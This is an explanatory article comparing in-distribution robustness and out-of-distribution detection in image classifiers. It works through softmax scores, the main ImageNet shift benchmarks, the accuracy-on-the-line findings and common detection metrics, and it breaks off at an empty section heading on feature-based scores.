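# In-distribution robustness and out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers

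## Two ways an image classifier can fail

An image classifier is a machine-learning system that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. In-distribution robustness is its ability to give the right label even when blur, noise, bad weather or an unusual drawing style makes a listed object harder to identify. Out-of-distribution detection is its ability to recognise when a picture shows something that is not on the list. Both matter for classifiers used on pictures from phones, hospital scanners or car cameras. Published results conflict on whether strength in one implies strength in the other.

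The thesis chapter *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know* discusses what a website that names dog breeds should do when a user uploads a photo of a cat. A fox is a harder case because it looks more like a dog. Suppose the site's classifier has learnt from ordinary photographs of dogs and receives four pictures: a sharp photo of a Shiba Inu (a small, reddish Japanese breed with pointed ears), a blurred photo of the same dog, a pencil sketch of it, and a sharp photo of a red fox.

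The right output is "Shiba Inu" for the sharp photo, and also for the blurred photo and the sketch, at least as long as a person who knows the breed could still name it. Every breed name is wrong for the fox, so the site should decline to answer or, as the thesis chapter proposes, answer with a warning that the picture lies outside the data the model learnt from.

A classifier that labels the blurred dog a beagle and one that labels the fox a Shiba Inu both output a wrong breed name, and the user cannot tell the two faults apart. The dog's breed is on the list of labels, so a classifier better at telling breeds apart would have identified it, but that classifier would still mislabel the fox because no label on the list is correct for it.

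### From pixels to a label, or to no label

Modern image classifiers are mostly neural networks, and they work in stages. The early layers turn the pixels into a long list of numbers called features, which in a dog classifier might respond to ear shape or coat texture (though rarely so neatly). The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each breed. That sum is the breed's logit, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, …, z_K of the K breeds into positive numbers that add up to 1:

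p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The site prints the breed with the largest p.

A classifier with only three breeds, Shiba Inu, husky and beagle, might give the fox photo the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 58.32. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the classifier labels the fox a Shiba Inu with a probability of 94%.

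A classifier trained on three breeds must assign them probabilities that add up to 1, with no option for "none of these". *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) makes the same point with a cat-and-dog model that has to label a cactus as one or the other. A 94% score for one breed can be calculated correctly, but it only compares that breed with the other two and assumes that one of the three is right.

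Softmax also discards information because it depends only on the differences between logits. The logits 10, 7 and 6 give exactly the same three probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, so a real Shiba Inu with far higher raw scores could end up at the same 94% as the fox. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The network gave one familiar picture a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. A summary score computed from the raw logits kept the two further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11.

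A fox can get a high logit for a dog breed because the network is trained only to tell breeds apart in pictures of dogs. Features that separate dogs from foxes don't reduce the training error, so the network may never learn them. Pointed ears and a red coat distinguish a Shiba Inu from a beagle, and a fox has both. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, demonstrated the effect by training a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. A detector that measured distance from the training features separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

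For the site to reject unfamiliar pictures, the developer must also choose a threshold λ and a score S(x), which the software computes from the network's response to the picture x. The site prints the breed if S(x) ≥ λ and otherwise declines. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Developers commonly set λ using familiar pictures alone, for instance so that 95% of them pass, because nobody can collect in advance everything users might upload.

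A threshold on the softmax output can work even if the output is not an accurate probability, as long as familiar pictures score higher than novel ones. If sharp photos of dogs typically get 0.99, a threshold of 0.95 accepts them and rejects the fox, which got 0.94. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) warns that people often mistake softmax output for the model's confidence, but this use doesn't depend on that interpretation.

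Suppose the classifier names the blurred dog's breed correctly, with a top probability of 0.84. Any threshold on that probability low enough to accept the blurred dog also accepts the fox.

In real networks, the scores of familiar and novel pictures overlap considerably. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested the softmax baseline at a threshold that passed 95% of familiar pictures. For a network trained on ten classes, 34.7% of the pictures from a different collection also passed, and for the same design trained on a hundred classes, 67.8% did. Using scores taken from the raw logits does not remove the problem. Li and colleagues tested several softmax and logit scores on 14 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and on average more than 60% of the novel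 pictures passed.

A detector can also mistake images of known classes for novel ones for reasons other than blur. Given a photo of a husky beside a beagle, the classifier may split the probability evenly between the two correct labels, which gives the photo a low score. When Li and colleagues selected ImageNet pictures to which several labels applied, the scores barely separated them from pictures of novel classes, with an AUROC of around 0.6.

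### Changes of appearance and changes of class

Statisticians describe the pictures a classifier receives and their correct labels with a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the picture and Y is the label. In the broadest sense, data are out of distribution when this joint distribution differs from the one that produced the training set. Because this definition covers the blurred dog, the sketch and the fox, researchers divide it into narrower categories.

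Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of images, P(X), that leaves the distribution of labels given an image, P(Y|X), unchanged. For example, a classifier may start receiving blurred photos and sketches, but the correct label for a sketch of a Shiba Inu is still "Shiba Inu". In practice, a change counts as covariate shift if it preserves the label.

Semantic shift is the appearance of new classes, and the cleanest definition compares the label lists. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) requires that the training labels and the new labels have no member in common, Y_train ∩ Y_new = ∅, so each new label had probability zero in training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) imposes the same condition. An image of a fox meets this condition for a classifier trained on a list of breeds, because "fox" is not on the list.

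Another definition of semantic shift, used in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), reverses the roles in covariate shift, so that P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays fixed. This definition does not cover a photo of a fox, because if P(X) stays fixed, the site goes on receiving the same pictures in the same proportions, and only their correct labels change. That could happen if a kennel club split one breed into two, so that some of the photos needed a new label.

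P(X) is a mixture of the pictures that each class produces, weighted by how common the class is. Foxes had zero weight in training and now have positive weight, so P(X) must change unless fox photos are statistically indistinguishable from a blend of dog photos. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a shift in P(Y) also shifts P(X). If the training distribution never produces a picture like a given fox photo, the training value of P(Y|X) for that photo is undefined, so there is no earlier value to compare with the new one. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines semantic shift through the relationship between input and label, but allows that it may also involve entirely different features.

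Pictures of novel classes can also differ from the training pictures in camera, background or source website, so a detector can do well on a test by reacting to those differences, with no sensitivity to the class of the object. To limit this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky drew the 637 novel classes in their test set from the larger database that contains the thousand ImageNet categories, so that all the pictures came from the same collection process.

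The label-list definition also leaves some cases unclear. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) treats novel classes as the clear case, since a dinosaur belongs to none of the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It treats altered pictures of familiar classes as ambiguous, since nobody can say how much blur puts a dog outside the distribution. Novel classes can be ambiguous too. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky consider a classifier for dogs and vehicles that is shown a cat. The cat is novel according to the list, but the network may have learnt to separate animals from vehicles, and under that rule the cat is just an unusual animal. A dingo would pose much the same problem for the breed website. Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should accept the blurred dog or flag it along with the fox.

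### What "robustness" refers to

In the term "in-distribution robustness", "in-distribution" refers to the classes. A blurred photo of a Shiba Inu counts as in-distribution if the breed is one of the training classes, even though the photo is, strictly, outside the distribution of sharp training photos. Researchers also use "robustness" for quantities that they measure in quite different ways.

Clean accuracy, P(f(x) = y), is the share of ordinary, previously unseen test photos that the classifier f labels correctly. Many people would not call this robustness, but we include it because much of the evidence on detection uses it.

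Accuracy under corruption or change of style is the share of correct labels on harder pictures of the same classes. For corruptions such as blur and fog, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write it as E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)], the probability that classifier f gives the corrupted image c(x) its correct label y, averaged over corruptions c. Simple corruption functions can't produce sketches, so researchers test changes of style by collecting a separate set of sketches or cartoons and counting the correct labels.

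Adversarial robustness is the share of images that keep their correct label under every alteration δ smaller than some budget b, which usually allows only changes too slight for a person to notice. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption as the average case and adversarial alteration as the worst case. An attacker computes δ from the classifier's responses, whereas a corruption such as fog does not depend on the classifier.

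A classifier can make fewer errors than another on clean images and still do worse on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this with two early networks, AlexNet and SqueezeNet. SqueezeNet made slightly fewer errors on clean images, 41.8% against 43.5%, but its mean corruption error was 104.4, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. The gap between performance on clean and altered images is much wider under attack, even for a network trained to withstand attacks. The best such network reported in *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) labelled 75.05% of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly, but 47.42% under a standard set of attacks.

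Papers use the phrase "OOD robustness" to mean different things. Mao and colleagues use it for accuracy on corrupted, sketched, stylised or other difficult pictures of familiar ImageNet classes. Krumpl and colleagues use it for the detection of novel classes. *CLIMP* (2026) presents a model that learns by matching pictures to text, and its section headed "OOD Robustness" reports accuracy on five variants of ImageNet. One of them, ImageNet-O, consists of classes from outside the usual thousand. A model that works from text can be given new class names, so its accuracy on ImageNet-O may be meaningful, but it measures how well the model names those classes, not whether it rejects images from classes it hasn't been given. A claim that a method "improves OOD robustness" may therefore refer to accuracy on difficult pictures of familiar classes or to detection of novel ones, and readers can tell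 which only by checking the test sets.

### The question, stated across models

Comparing a collection of classifiers can show whether the more accurate or more robust ones are also better at detecting novel classes. The comparison requires measuring each classifier's clean accuracy, accuracy under corruption or change of style, and adversarial robustness, as well as how well a score computed from the same classifier separates pictures of familiar classes from pictures of novel ones. The relationship with detection may differ among the first three measures, and it may also depend on the score.

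Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found a positive correlation between a classifier's clean accuracy on its known classes and its ability to detect images that belong to none of them. They noted that one could reasonably expect the opposite, since a stronger classifier might have overfitted to the classes it was trained on.

The question is whether model A, which is better than model B at naming blurred dogs, is also better at rejecting foxes. This comparison between models is easy to confuse with a comparison between pictures. A single model may score both blurred dogs and foxes lower than sharp dogs, but that doesn't show whether A's advantage on blurred dogs extends to foxes.

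If more robust classifiers tend to be better detectors, a hospital choosing between two finished models can use robustness as evidence of detection ability, whatever the reason for the link. A developer who plans to add blurred pictures to the training set, in the hope of catching more novel objects, needs to know whether making a model more robust also makes it a better detector. A correlation across existing models cannot show this, because a larger network or training set might improve both abilities while blur training improves only robustness. Vaze and colleagues reported one such case, in which a vision transformer departed from their trend, and they pointed out that its earlier training had included categories that the test counted as unseen.

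Krumpl and colleagues object that earlier comparisons changed the network's design, capacity and sometimes training data together. They compared 56 models that shared one design and one training set and differed only in training method. This removes the most obvious confounders but does not isolate accuracy as a cause, since a training method can affect accuracy through one mechanism and detection through another.

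## Measuring accuracy under corruption and shift

Accuracy is useful only on images whose correct label is one the classifier can output. Every dog-breed classifier scores 0% on photos of foxes, so accuracy on those photos can't distinguish a good classifier from a bad one. Tests of in-distribution robustness therefore include only familiar classes, and a high score on them doesn't measure how well a classifier handles novel classes.

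Most widely used tests start from ImageNet. Researchers measure clean accuracy on its validation set, 50,000 photographs that they keep out of training, and compare all other results with that baseline.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruption algorithms to the ImageNet validation photographs. Three add noise like that caused by low light, the discrete nature of light, and bit errors. Four imitate the blur caused by poor focus, camera motion, zooming, and frosted glass. Four weather corruptions add snow, frost, or fog, or change the brightness. Four digital corruptions change the contrast, stretch the image elastically, pixelate it, or apply JPEG compression. Each algorithm runs at five severities, so every photograph yields 75 altered copies, for a total of 3.75 million images.

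Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, though they allow cropping, mirroring and other kinds of distortion. Earlier work found that a network trained on one type of blur did not generalize to other types. A network trained on all fifteen corruptions might therefore do well on the test and still fail on a sixteenth.

Fog usually hides an object more than extra brightness does, so raw error rates for different corruptions are hard to compare. The benchmark divides them by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E_s is a network's error rate at severity s of some corruption, and A_s is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

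CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Suppose a network mislabels 30%, 38%, 46%, 58% and 68% of the pictures as the fog thickens, while AlexNet mislabels 60%, 70%, 80%, 92% and 98%. The network's corruption error for fog is the ratio of the sums, 240/400 = 0.60, usually written as 60. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Both measures are easy to misread as error rates. In this example, the network's average error rate in fog is 48%, although its corruption error is 60.

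A network can get a low mCE just by making fewer mistakes on all pictures, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error from every term. If the network above mislabels 24% of clean pictures and AlexNet 44%, the sums fall to 120 and 180, and the relative corruption error is 67. Among real networks, ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in relative robustness between the AlexNet and ResNet families. The newer networks had lower mCE mainly because they made fewer errors overall.

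Synthetic blur might not resemble the blur in real photographs. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, checked this by searching Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". They collected 1,000 pictures from 100 classes and found that classifiers' performance on the synthetic blurs tracked their performance on the real ones.

### New photographs, drawings and sketches

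ImageNet-V2 is a test set designed to differ as little as possible from the original ImageNet validation set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) suspected that years of tuning against that validation set had inflated published scores, so in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* they repeated the original procedure to collect 10,000 new images. They took candidates from Flickr with upload dates similar to those of the original images, and paid workers selected the ones that showed the class from grids of 48. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best network dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%.

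Overfitting turned out to be an unlikely cause. The networks kept almost the same ranking on the new images, and the more accurate ones lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues instead blame small differences in how hard the images are, and they have a striking demonstration. They built three versions of the test from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates, and varied only how many workers had to have picked an image:

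| How the ten images per class were chosen | Average share of workers who picked each image | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random among images picked by at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten picked most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

A 14-point swing can thus come from a detail of data cleaning that few readers of a benchmark table would ask about. Even the matching was imperfect. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues cite a later estimate that the drop shrinks to 3.6% after correcting for statistical biases in how ImageNet-V2 was built.

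Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues built ImageNet-R to test a larger change of appearance. It contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The original ImageNet annotators were told to exclude such pictures. The team searched mostly on Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", had paid workers pick the correct results, and had graduate students check those. They chose classes with many renditions, such as strawberries rather than radiators, and avoided pairs that annotators could hardly tell apart in a drawing, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. ResNet-50 mislabelled 7.9% of ordinary photographs of these classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

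ImageNet-Sketch covers all thousand classes, with 50 black-and-white sketches of each. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) describes how the researchers searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, then removed irrelevant results by hand. Where fewer than 50 sketches remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so the scores for those classes are based on fewer than 50 independent pictures. AlexNet labelled 12% of the sketches correctly.

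### Images chosen because a network failed

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photos of 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on them. They deleted a photo if either version labelled any of ten crops correctly, or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 photos to 8,925. A further filter, which kept any one misclassification from dominating, left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of those by hand. The same paper introduced ImageNet-O, a companion set of novel classes for testing out-of-distribution detection.

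This way of choosing images biases the scores. Suppose ResNet-50 and a rival network each label 90% of a large pool of photos correctly, and a researcher keeps only the photos that ResNet-50 got wrong. ResNet-50 now scores 0%. The rival scores 90% if its mistakes are independent of ResNet-50's, and 0% if the two make exactly the same mistakes. What the researcher has measured is

P(rival correct | ResNet-50 wrong),

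which depends on how much the rival resembles ResNet-50 as well as on how good it is. No fair comparison with ResNet-50 itself is possible on such a set. The filter also collects mislabelled photos, since a wrong tag looks exactly like a classifier's mistake, and this is why the final check by hand matters so much.

ImageNet-A is still useful despite this bias. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, scored about 2% on it, against roughly 90% on ordinary photos of the same classes. If its mistakes were independent of those made by the network used for filtering, its accuracy would have stayed near 90%, so the two networks must share most of their weak points, as Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues argue. They estimate that their graduate students label about 90% of the set correctly. Still, accuracy on ImageNet-A is a poor guide to how often a network would fail on a typical day's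 uploads, because the photos were selected for difficulty (about one dragonfly photo in nine got past the first filter).

### Changing the light and the camera

ImageNet-C alters pictures after the camera has stored them. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built ImageNet-ES by varying the lighting and camera settings when the pictures were taken. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of the screen, with the lamps on and off and with different sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture settings.

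ResNet-50 correctly labelled 86.3% of the original images and 50.2% of the test photographs taken at manual settings. Its accuracy was 32.2% with automatic exposure and 80.1% with the best manual settings. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look right to people, but some of the settings at which the network was most accurate produced washed-out pictures that people found hard to make out.

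ImageNet-ES also showed that gains on one test need not carry over to another. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 with two strong methods of digital alteration, DeepAugment and AugMix, along with milder ones. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES. Adding real photographs from the studio to the training set raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES to 53.7%. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is also artificial, since a flat, glowing screen does not reflect light or cast shadows as a real object does.

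### Where the leading models stand

*DINOv3* (2025), the paper on an image encoder of the same name, compares several leading encoders. The researchers freeze each encoder, train a linear classifier on its features with ordinary ImageNet photographs, and then test that classifier on the altered sets. PEcore and SigLIP 2 learnt from images with accompanying text, and the other three learnt from images alone. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly, except those for ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

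| Encoder | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 24.1 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 40.0 |

Models have little room left to improve on two of these tests. Accuracy on ImageNet-R has risen from 36% with ResNet-50 to 92%, and PEcore's 89.0% on ImageNet-A is about the same as the graduate students' accuracy. There is more room for improvement on ImageNet-Sketch. The gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 has narrowed to 7 or 8 points for the largest encoders, while six smaller ones tested in *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) lost between 8.6 and 9.9 points. Researchers still use all of these tests. For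 example, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a study of methods that adjust a model while it is in use, evaluates them on V2, Sketch, A, R and C.

High scores on these tests may no longer show robustness. The tests were designed for networks that had trained on clean ImageNet photographs and had never seen fog or cartoons. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that collections scraped from the web, such as LAION's, already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They also cite evidence that the style-based test sets overlap with LAION-400M. A model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen the corruptions before. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues raised the same worry in 2020 about a network trained on Instagram pictures, which include many drawings.

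Li, Klein and colleagues responded with six distortions strange enough to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and others break it into bent vertical lines or a checkerboard of light and dark. On a task simplified to 16 broad classes, a large vision transformer correctly labelled 99.8% of clean pictures, but only 45.2% of mosaics and 24.6% of pictures covered with stickers. After fine-tuning on the same distortions, it reached 80.6% and 67.4%. Average accuracy over all six rose from 57% to 88%, which gives some idea of how much prior exposure could raise scores on the older tests.

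Exposure does not explain all recent progress, though. On the new distortions, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, who had 2.5 seconds per picture. Only a few years earlier, people had been far ahead on tests of this kind. ImageNet-C is contaminated for models trained on web data, and its scores have begun to bunch together, but the models seem to have become better at recognising familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions.

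### Does clean accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

The rankings on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 agree so closely that Recht and colleagues could summarise the relation in a line:

accuracy on V2 = 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2 points

A network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 68.6% on ImageNetV2. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for similar linear relationships on other datasets. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on an ordinary one.

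The points fall closest to a straight line after a probit transformation, which replaces an accuracy a by Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If a shift lowers every model by half a unit on the probit scale, the points form a straight line, but the models lose different amounts of accuracy. A model at 84.1% (probit 1) falls to 69.1%, a loss of 15 percentage points, while a model at 97.7% (probit 2) falls to 93.3%, a loss of about 4.

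Miller and colleagues found that a straight line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on ImageNet-V2 explained 99.6% of the variance across 219 models. For CIFAR-10 images with added fog, the figure was 99.0%. Training for longer, using more data of the same kind or changing the network size moved models along the line but not off it.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give each network a single skill s and each picture a difficulty τ, and let the chance of a correct label be Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

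Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A second test set changes μ and σ but not a model's skill s, so both probit accuracies are linear functions of s, and plotting one against the other across models gives a line. This mainly assumes that the same skill determines accuracy on both test sets. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation, and the assumption clearly fails where networks reach the same clean accuracy by relying on different cues.

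Miller and colleagues found such a failure in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images used for tumour detection. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. The pattern also failed on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise.

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, suggest that a linear relationship between clean and shifted accuracy is less typical than the ImageNet results imply. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and examined 172 pairs of training and shifted test sets with the same classes. In some pairs, shifted accuracy rose linearly with clean accuracy. In others, networks with nearly the same clean accuracy differed widely under shift, all networks failed under shift, or there was no visible pattern. Clean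 accuracy was still the best single predictor of shifted accuracy among the measures taken on the original data, and adding accuracy under synthetic corruption barely improved the prediction. Accuracy on another naturally shifted dataset was a better predictor than either. Testing a classifier on cartoons is therefore a better way to predict its accuracy on sketches than testing it on images with artificial fog.

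In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) report a pattern that Wenzel and colleagues never saw, in which better clean accuracy goes with worse shifted accuracy. They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. Within a single network, more passes tended to raise accuracy on the training hospitals and lower it on the new one. The trade-off was even clearer in another set of models, which they had trained to rely on different features from one another.

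They also explain why others had missed it. When they plotted all ten networks together, using only the models trained for ten passes, the falling patterns were hidden in the vertical spread of points that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. They found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets. The simplest example is Waterbirds, where the background goes with one type of bird in the training data and the other type in the test data, so relying on the background raises a model's accuracy on data like the training set and lowers it on the test data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that a negative correlation can also arise when noisy training data lead a model to use features irrelevant to the label.

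These results don't overturn the trend among ImageNet models, which differ from one another far more than Teney's retrained last layers do. But developers commonly save a model after every pass through the training data and keep the one with the best clean accuracy. The results show that this practice may discard the model that would have done best at a new hospital.

### Predicting shifted accuracy without shifted pictures

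Fitting the line between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at a new hospital requires labelled images from that hospital. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) removes the need for those labels. How often pairs of models agree often follows a line too, and that line can be used in place of the accuracy line. The method still needs images from the new hospital and several models to compare.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, try to do without the new pictures. Their score compares a model's output probabilities on pairs of ordinary pictures. SV is the average squared distance between the outputs for two pictures of the same class, and AV is the same average for two pictures of different classes. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

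STAMP = 1 − SV / AV

If SV is 0.3 and AV is 1.5, the score is 0.8. A high score means the output changes with the object but little with lighting, pose or background. Mahbub and Biswas expect such a model to be more robust when those conditions shift.

Scoring 27 ImageNet models with STAMP used 2,000 pairs of each kind and took about 12 seconds per model. The STAMP ranking almost perfectly matched the ranking by accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions and places (rank correlation 0.984). The correlation was at least 0.905 on four other sets, including ImageNet-A, -R and -C. Clean accuracy alone would produce much of this agreement. After controlling for it, the lowest correlation was 0.662, on ImageNet-C, so STAMP seems to add information beyond clean accuracy.

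The evidence from chest X-rays is weaker. Across 44 models, STAMP's rank correlation with performance at three outside sources of X-rays was between 0.844 and 0.855. But when Mahbub and Biswas used probit-scaled values, performance on the original X-rays correlated slightly better than STAMP at all three, though the differences were not statistically significant. On a fourth collection, labelled only for pneumonia, STAMP's rank correlation was 0.311, rising to 0.663 when they computed the score for pneumonia alone. STAMP also ranks models without estimating their accuracy, so a hospital could use it to choose between two models but not to decide whether the better one is good enough.

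Their mathematical argument assumes covariate shift, so it covers the blurred Shiba Inu and the sketch but not the fox, for which there is no accuracy to predict.

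## Measuring the detection of novel classes

A detection test needs a trained classifier, a test set of images from its familiar classes, and several sets of images from classes it wasn't trained to recognize. Researchers compute a score for every image and measure how well the scores separate the familiar set from each novel one. Classification errors on familiar images don't matter, so a husky classified as a beagle still counts as a success if its score is high enough.

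For years, most of these tests used tiny images. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found that 87% used CIFAR-10. Researchers often treated one whole dataset as familiar and another as novel, but Recalcati and colleagues argue that an image's source doesn't determine whether it is novel. When they gave a scene classifier an ImageNet photo labelled "alp", it answered "mountain". A test that treats all of ImageNet as novel would require the detector to reject that photo, although most users would be happy with the answer.

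### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector gives four photos of dogs the scores 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60, and three photos of other animals the scores 0.94, 0.70 and 0.50. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to pair a dog with another animal. The first two dogs outscore all three other animals, the third outscores two and the fourth outscores one, so the dog has the higher score in 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 pairs. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the dog scores higher, which is 9/12, or 75%. Squaring every score would leave it at 75%, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

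AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector in use needs one to decide which photos to reject. FPR95 is the percentage of novel photos that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar photos pass. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 familiar and 1,000 novel photos, and the threshold lets the 950 highest-scoring familiar photos pass. If 400 novel photos also pass, the FPR95 is 40%. The detector has rejected 600 novel photos and 50 familiar ones, so about 92% of its rejections are correct.

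Now suppose only 1% of real uploads are novel. Of 10,000 uploads, 100 are novel, and the same threshold rejects 60 of them. It also rejects 495 of the 9,900 familiar photos, or 5%. Only 60 of the 555 rejected photos, or 11%, are novel, although the AUROC and FPR95 are the same as before. Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would reject 495 familiar photos along with the 100 novel ones. That may be tolerable if a rejection only triggers a warning, but a clinic that sent every rejected scan to a specialist would pay mostly for reviews of false alarms.

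Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* also reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), because it takes into account how rare the target is. Their digit classifier got 1.7% of test images wrong. Its top softmax probability detected those errors with an AUROC of 97% but an AUPR of only 48%. However, an AUPR figure applies only to the mix of images in the test.

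### Scores from the classifier's outputs

Three common scores use only the logits z₁, …, z_K. In each case a higher value means a more familiar image:

MSP = max p_k

MLS = max z_k

energy score = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

For the fox, with logits 4, 1 and 0, the MSP is 0.936, the MLS is 4 and the energy score is 4.07. For an image with logits 10, 7 and 6, the MSP is still 0.936, but the other two scores are 10 and 10.07. The three scores are related by log MSP = MLS − energy score. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the energy score, point out that both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the signal. Vaze and colleagues similarly prefer the MLS because novel images tend to produce features of smaller overall magnitude, and softmax removes much of the information about that magnitude.

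The MSP has a further weakness when the list contains many similar classes. If a classifier gives an obvious dog logits of 10 for husky, 10 for malamute and 0 for a third class, the MSP is only 0.5, while the MLS is still 10. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores on an ImageNet classifier, with photographs of textures as the novel images. The MLS cut the FPR95 from 68% to 56%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are quite distinct, the MLS raised the average AUROC by only 0.14 points, which may be why earlier researchers overlooked it.

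The best detection score can depend on the measure. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on six novel datasets and found that the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC by only one point. On the texture photographs, it improved the FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8% but lowered the AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the energy score follows the probability density of the images, so that rarer images score lower. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because adding 5 to all of an image's logits raises its energy score by 5 without changing the training loss, which depends only on the softmax probabilities.

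### Scores from internal features

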